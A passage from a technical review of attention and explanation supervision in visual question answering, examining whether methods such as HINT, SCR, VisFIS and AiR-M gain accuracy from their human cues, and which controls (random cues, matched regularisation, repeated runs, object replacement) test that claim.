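| Learned (57% on S) | 95% | 50% |
| Random | 92.5% | 70% |
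| All on the cause C | 90% | 90% |

Random attention lowers accuracy on the ordinary test but raises it by 20 points on the shifted test, because the layer follows S in only half of the cases where the inputs disagree. An uninformative change to attention can therefore improve accuracy on a shifted test, even when the model's answers depend heavily on attention.

*Attention in Reasoning* also contains a case where accuracy rose while attention got worse. Attention supervision mining, one of the methods it compares, takes its attention targets from objects mentioned in text. This method raised UpDn's accuracy on GQA from 51.3% to 53.0%. But the supervised network's attention matched the relevant objects less well than the unsupervised network's did, for all eight kinds of reasoning step that Chen and colleagues distinguish, such as finding an object or comparing two. Better attention, at least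 by this measure, therefore cannot explain the gain.

The paper's own method, AiR-M, trains the network to predict each reasoning step and to attend to the objects that step needs. It raised accuracy to 53.5% and improved attention for seven of the eight kinds of step. With the attention targets alone, accuracy fell to 50.3%, so the targets helped only when the network also learned the steps. Training with random targets for the same steps would show how much of the gain depends on correct attention.

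### Later replies to the negative result

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) added four terms to the training loss. Together, these train the network to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only irrelevant regions, to have little sensitivity to irrelevant regions, and to match human importance scores. On one dataset, this raised accuracy on shifted data by up to 4.7 points. They also repeated the random-cue test, and this time random cues did not produce the improvement.

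The comparison is not entirely neutral, because VisFIS removes regions from the picture during training. Random cues can lead it to remove the object a question asks about while the label stays the same. This may do harm, much as LeaF's random-masking control could delete a number that a solution needed. Ying and colleagues also trained networks without human cues to answer correctly when randomly chosen regions were removed. This helps separate the value of the cues from the effect of seeing incomplete pictures.

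They also found that answers were more accurate when the importance scores both matched human judgement and faithfully described the network. Scores that matched human judgement but were not faithful showed no such link. This could explain why HINT's better rankings did not lead to better answers, though the finding is a correlation across questions.

Another possible explanation is that the human cues were poor. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that researchers usually match cues to regions by location alone. If the detector mistakes a cow for a dog, the loss trains the network to rely on a "dog" when the answer is "cow". In their GQA experiments, the detector correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of training questions. Matching by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant,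 and matching by content as well reduced this to 2.6.

They corrected wrong objects and added missing ones in the training data, then trained UpDn with four losses. The table shows percent accuracy on the questions in a shifted test set whose relevant objects the detector had found.

| Added loss | Original objects | Corrected objects, cues matched by location | Corrected objects, cues matched by content |
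|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Attention weights | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

With the original objects, supervising attention weights slightly lowered accuracy. With corrected objects and accurate cues, it added 3.6 points, more than HINT or SCR. More accurate cues helped every method, as one would expect if the information in them matters, but they helped HINT and SCR by less than one point. Correcting the objects alone added 6.6 points, more than any of the losses added on top of that correction.

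Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where people wrote the questions and the annotations cover far fewer kinds of object. Their results suggest that accurate cues can help when a question refers clearly to objects in the picture, but they do not refute the finding that the original gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP came from something other than better attention.

### Tests for a claim about learned influence

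Researchers who claim that a loss improved accuracy by teaching the network which inputs matter should repeat the training with random and inverted cues. If the gain remains, the information in the cues did not cause it. In the two-input example, the gain from labelling the cause would pass this test, because labelling the correlate brought no gain. When a method deletes inputs, the random version should delete inputs that matter as little as the ones the method deletes.

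A comparison with matched regularisation tests whether the gain comes merely from fitting the training data less closely. The control should be a simple penalty that uses no cues, tuned as carefully as the proposed loss and strong enough to lower training accuracy by a similar amount. HINT and SCR do no better than such a penalty. For losses that compare learned with uniform attention, the control can instead give the ordinary prediction loss more weight, since this had the same effect on attention as the comparison loss in the two-input example.

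Repeated runs show whether a gain could be due to chance. Causal Attention Tuning's largest gain came from a single random seed, and the confidence intervals in the 2026 study of emotions in faces mostly overlapped. The analysis also has to account for variation between runs. Shrestha and colleagues averaged five runs before comparing accuracy across 5,000 groups of questions, so their significance test reflects only variation between questions. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two methods are equal. The difference of at most 0.2 points is stronger evidence that the cues had little effect.

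A shifted test can reveal that a network improved on ordinary data by relying more on a correlate. If researchers know the direction of the shift, however, a method can succeed by favouring answers that were rare in training. Researchers should therefore test the same trained network on shifted data, ordinary data and data where the correlate is random. They also must not use the shifted test to choose settings. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes common practice with VQA-CP as flawed but follows it, reporting accuracy from the training epoch that scored highest on the test itself.

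Even a properly conducted shifted test may not require the network to use the cause. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested UpDn on a shifted version of GQA. It answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but relied on the relevant objects for only about a third of those correct answers (14.9% of all questions).

To rule this out, researchers can change inputs whose true influence they know. Reich and Schultz took questions whose answer is the name of an object and replaced that object in the network's input, for example changing a cat into a dog, so that the same question had a different correct answer. UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% before the replacement and 16.3% after it, and only 3.7% of its answers after the replacement were correct without relying on the relevant objects. The inputs were descriptions built from word vectors, so the test does not show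 how a network would respond to an edited photograph. A complete test should also change irrelevant objects and check that the answer stays the same, as Rahimi and colleagues could do with bystanders in the simulated crowd.

This last test measures what a network relies on but does not show which part of its training caused that reliance. Reich and Schultz trained UpDn with corrected objects and without an attention loss, and its accuracy on the changed questions rose from 16.3% to 64.4%. If a network trained with an attention loss does equally well, we can tell whether the loss contributed only by comparing it with a network trained on the same data without that loss.
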